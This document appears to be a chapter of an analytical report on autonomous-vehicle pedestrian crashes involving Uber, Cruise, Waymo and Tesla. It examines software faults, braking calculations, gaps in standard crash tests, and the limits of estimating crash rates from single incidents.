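These estimates assume that the woman would still have been in the car's path, but braking delays the car's arrival and gives a pedestrian more time to walk clear. Volvo simulated how the SUV's original PAEB, which Uber's set-up switched off whenever the ADS was driving, would have responded. In 17 of 20 variations on the woman's movements, the car slowed enough for her to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. These results are a best case because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

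After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on, removed the pause, let braking build up four times as fast and stopped discarding past positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h.

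### Would a standard test have exposed the fault?

A standard test with a walking dummy might not have revealed the problem. Uber's software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. It might have classified a dummy without a bicycle as a pedestrian and braked in time. The crash also happened at more than 60 km/h, the highest speed in the Euro NCAP and US crossing tests.

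Testing each component separately could also have missed the fault. A test that checked only whether the detector found an object would have counted the woman as detected 5.6 seconds before impact. A simulator with ground-truth perception would have given the predictor the correct classification throughout, so the predictor would have kept her past positions. Testers needed to run the detector and predictor together, with a pedestrian who was hard to classify, to expose the fault.

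Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train its operators for such crossings, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing this way while the software was driving.

### San Francisco, 2023: a second impact after a hit-and-run

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her and then dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise (2024) published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in both documents.

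The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. While she crossed the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from 9 to 22 km/h, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. She left the lane, but oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the next one, where the Nissan hit her at 35 km/h. Almost two seconds before the impact, the taxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision, but it did not account for that possibility when it planned the taxi's path.

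The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. Exponent calculated that a brake command at that moment would have narrowly prevented contact. The command came 0.25 seconds before contact, and the taxi hit her at 30 km/h. With a more realistic total delay of half a second, the taxi would still have hit her, but at about 20 km/h.

Exponent also says that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its braking calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the second impact, and a car travelling at 28 km/h with a half-second delay needs only 1 second to stop. Exponent is more convincing about human drivers, who it estimates need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds just to react to someone landing in their lane, and so would probably have hit her too.

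Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible, because the company was trying to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

### What the Cruise taxi did after the impact

The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath it, and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. Cruise's software responded according to where it registered the impact. It would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but pull over to get out of traffic after a side collision.

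Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in the lidar's view. The software estimated her position incorrectly and recorded a side collision. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map caused the software to look for another place to stop.

The taxi dragged the pedestrian at up to 12 km/h. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel slip, which triggered a fault response that stopped the taxi. Without that response, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 metres. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already moving.

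A test that ends when the car touches the dummy cannot reveal this failure. Extending a simulation past contact may not be reliable, since objects' positions in CARLA varied most between runs after an impact. It would be simpler to run a physical test in which testers place a dummy partly under a stopped car, make the software register a collision and check that the car stays where it is. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it is clear where every pedestrian is, including anyone underneath.

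A car can also cause harm by staying still. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a Waymo taxi in Scottsdale, Arizona, that stopped on a teenage passenger's foot and stayed there until emergency services lifted the car. Waymo said the passenger had opened the door and tried to get out while the taxi was moving. A car's software may not be able to determine which movement would free someone, so a remote operator or rescuer may have to decide.

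Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Anyone using them as crash data would have recorded the collision but missed the software's most serious failure. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles.

### Santa Monica, 2026: a child between stopped cars

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the weather was clear and the road was dry. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph school zone, 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone.

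The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and hurried across the road between that car and the SUV in front of it. She was crossing from the taxi's left and had almost cleared its path when it hit her near its front right headlamp. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says the taxi detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates, using a reference-driver model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph, with more than five times the kinetic energy of an impact at 6 mph. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms that the taxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but gives no impact speed.

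The difference between the two impact speeds corresponds to a small difference in reaction time. In metres per second, 17, 14 and 6 mph are 7.60, 6.26 and 2.68. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the distances they cover while braking before they hit the girl are:

software: (7.60² − 2.68²) / (2 × 8) = 3.16 m

human: (7.60² − 6.26²) / (2 × 8) = 1.16 m

The software therefore starts braking 2 metres earlier. At 7.60 m/s, a car covers that distance in 0.26 seconds, so Waymo's claim implies that its software reacted about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person would have.

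That is plausible, but the 14 mph figure is sensitive to small errors in the model. The impact speed would be about 12 mph if the human driver reacted a tenth of a second sooner than Waymo assumes, and about 16 mph if the driver reacted a tenth of a second later.

### Would a careful driver have been going slower?

Waymo compared its taxi with a human driver in the same situation, already travelling at 17 mph. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman argues that a careful driver would have avoided the need for a panic stop by adapting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hit the girl harder. The taxi may therefore have driven more safely than a typical driver but less safely than a careful one.

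A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. The taxi braked for about 3.2 metres before it hit the girl. If it had still been travelling at 15 mph, the limit that applied 12 metres earlier, braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it in 2.8 metres, just short of her.

A human driver could also have compensated for a slower reaction by slowing down. If the software's total delay was half a second, the attentive human driver in Waymo's comparison would have had a delay of about 0.76 seconds. At 13.6 mph, 3.4 mph below the taxi's approach speed, that driver could have stopped before hitting the girl.

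Euro NCAP's test with a child emerging from behind parked vehicles closely resembles this collision, but the tester sets the car's speed. The test can therefore measure how quickly the car brakes, but not whether the software would have slowed down near a school. To test that, engineers could build a street with a school entrance and a queue of cars, and let the ADS choose the speed before they send out the dummy.

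NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January 2026 and, according to Axios, planned to examine whether the taxi had driven cautiously enough in a school zone. When NTSB published its preliminary report on 3 March, it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause.

### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies entirely on cameras. If glare or dust stops the cameras from working properly, the software is supposed to detect the problem and warn the driver.

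NHTSA began investigating this warning function in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, a Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to The Verge's *Nhtsa tesla full self driving investigation crashes* (2024).

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says the software in the crashes NHTSA reviewed did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

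Tesla began developing an update to the warning function in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, with six more recent incidents to examine. The agency is concerned about both the original warning function and the updated one. It must complete this stage before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

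NHTSA's findings suggest that the software failed to detect that its cameras were impaired. But the agency's summaries do not reconstruct the collision that killed the pedestrian, so they do not establish whether the software missed the pedestrian, detected them too late or predicted their path wrongly.

The standard pedestrian tests would probably not expose this problem. Euro NCAP runs its track tests in clear air and measures braking and collision warnings, not warnings about impaired cameras. When testers thicken the fog or increase the glare in a weather hall, they could also record the time between the system's warning to the driver and the moment it stops detecting the dummy. Even the attentive UN model driver needs 2.4 seconds to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road, so a warning immediately before impact comes too late for the driver to stop.

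### Estimating a rate from one crash

One well-documented collision can show that a design can fail in a particular way, but not how often it does. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and Uber had not corrected the fault. The crash does not show how often the software misclassified a pedestrian on those earlier drives.

Cruise described the San Francisco collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One injury in five million miles is a rate of 0.2 per million, with a 95 percent interval of 0.005 to 1.1. That range includes both estimates for human drivers in the earlier comparison with Waymo, 0.084 and 0.34 pedestrian crashes per million miles. One injury is therefore too few to tell whether Cruise's cars hit pedestrians more or less often than human drivers did.

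NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how many miles Teslas drove with the system on in glare, dust or similar conditions.

Testers can still learn more from a single collision by varying its details, as Volvo did with the walking speed and direction of the woman in the Tempe crash. They could also vary what she was pushing, the lighting and the road's grip. If they replay only the original crash, a fix could pass even if it works only for that exact path and speed. Testing a range of similar crossings would show whether the software can handle the general situation.
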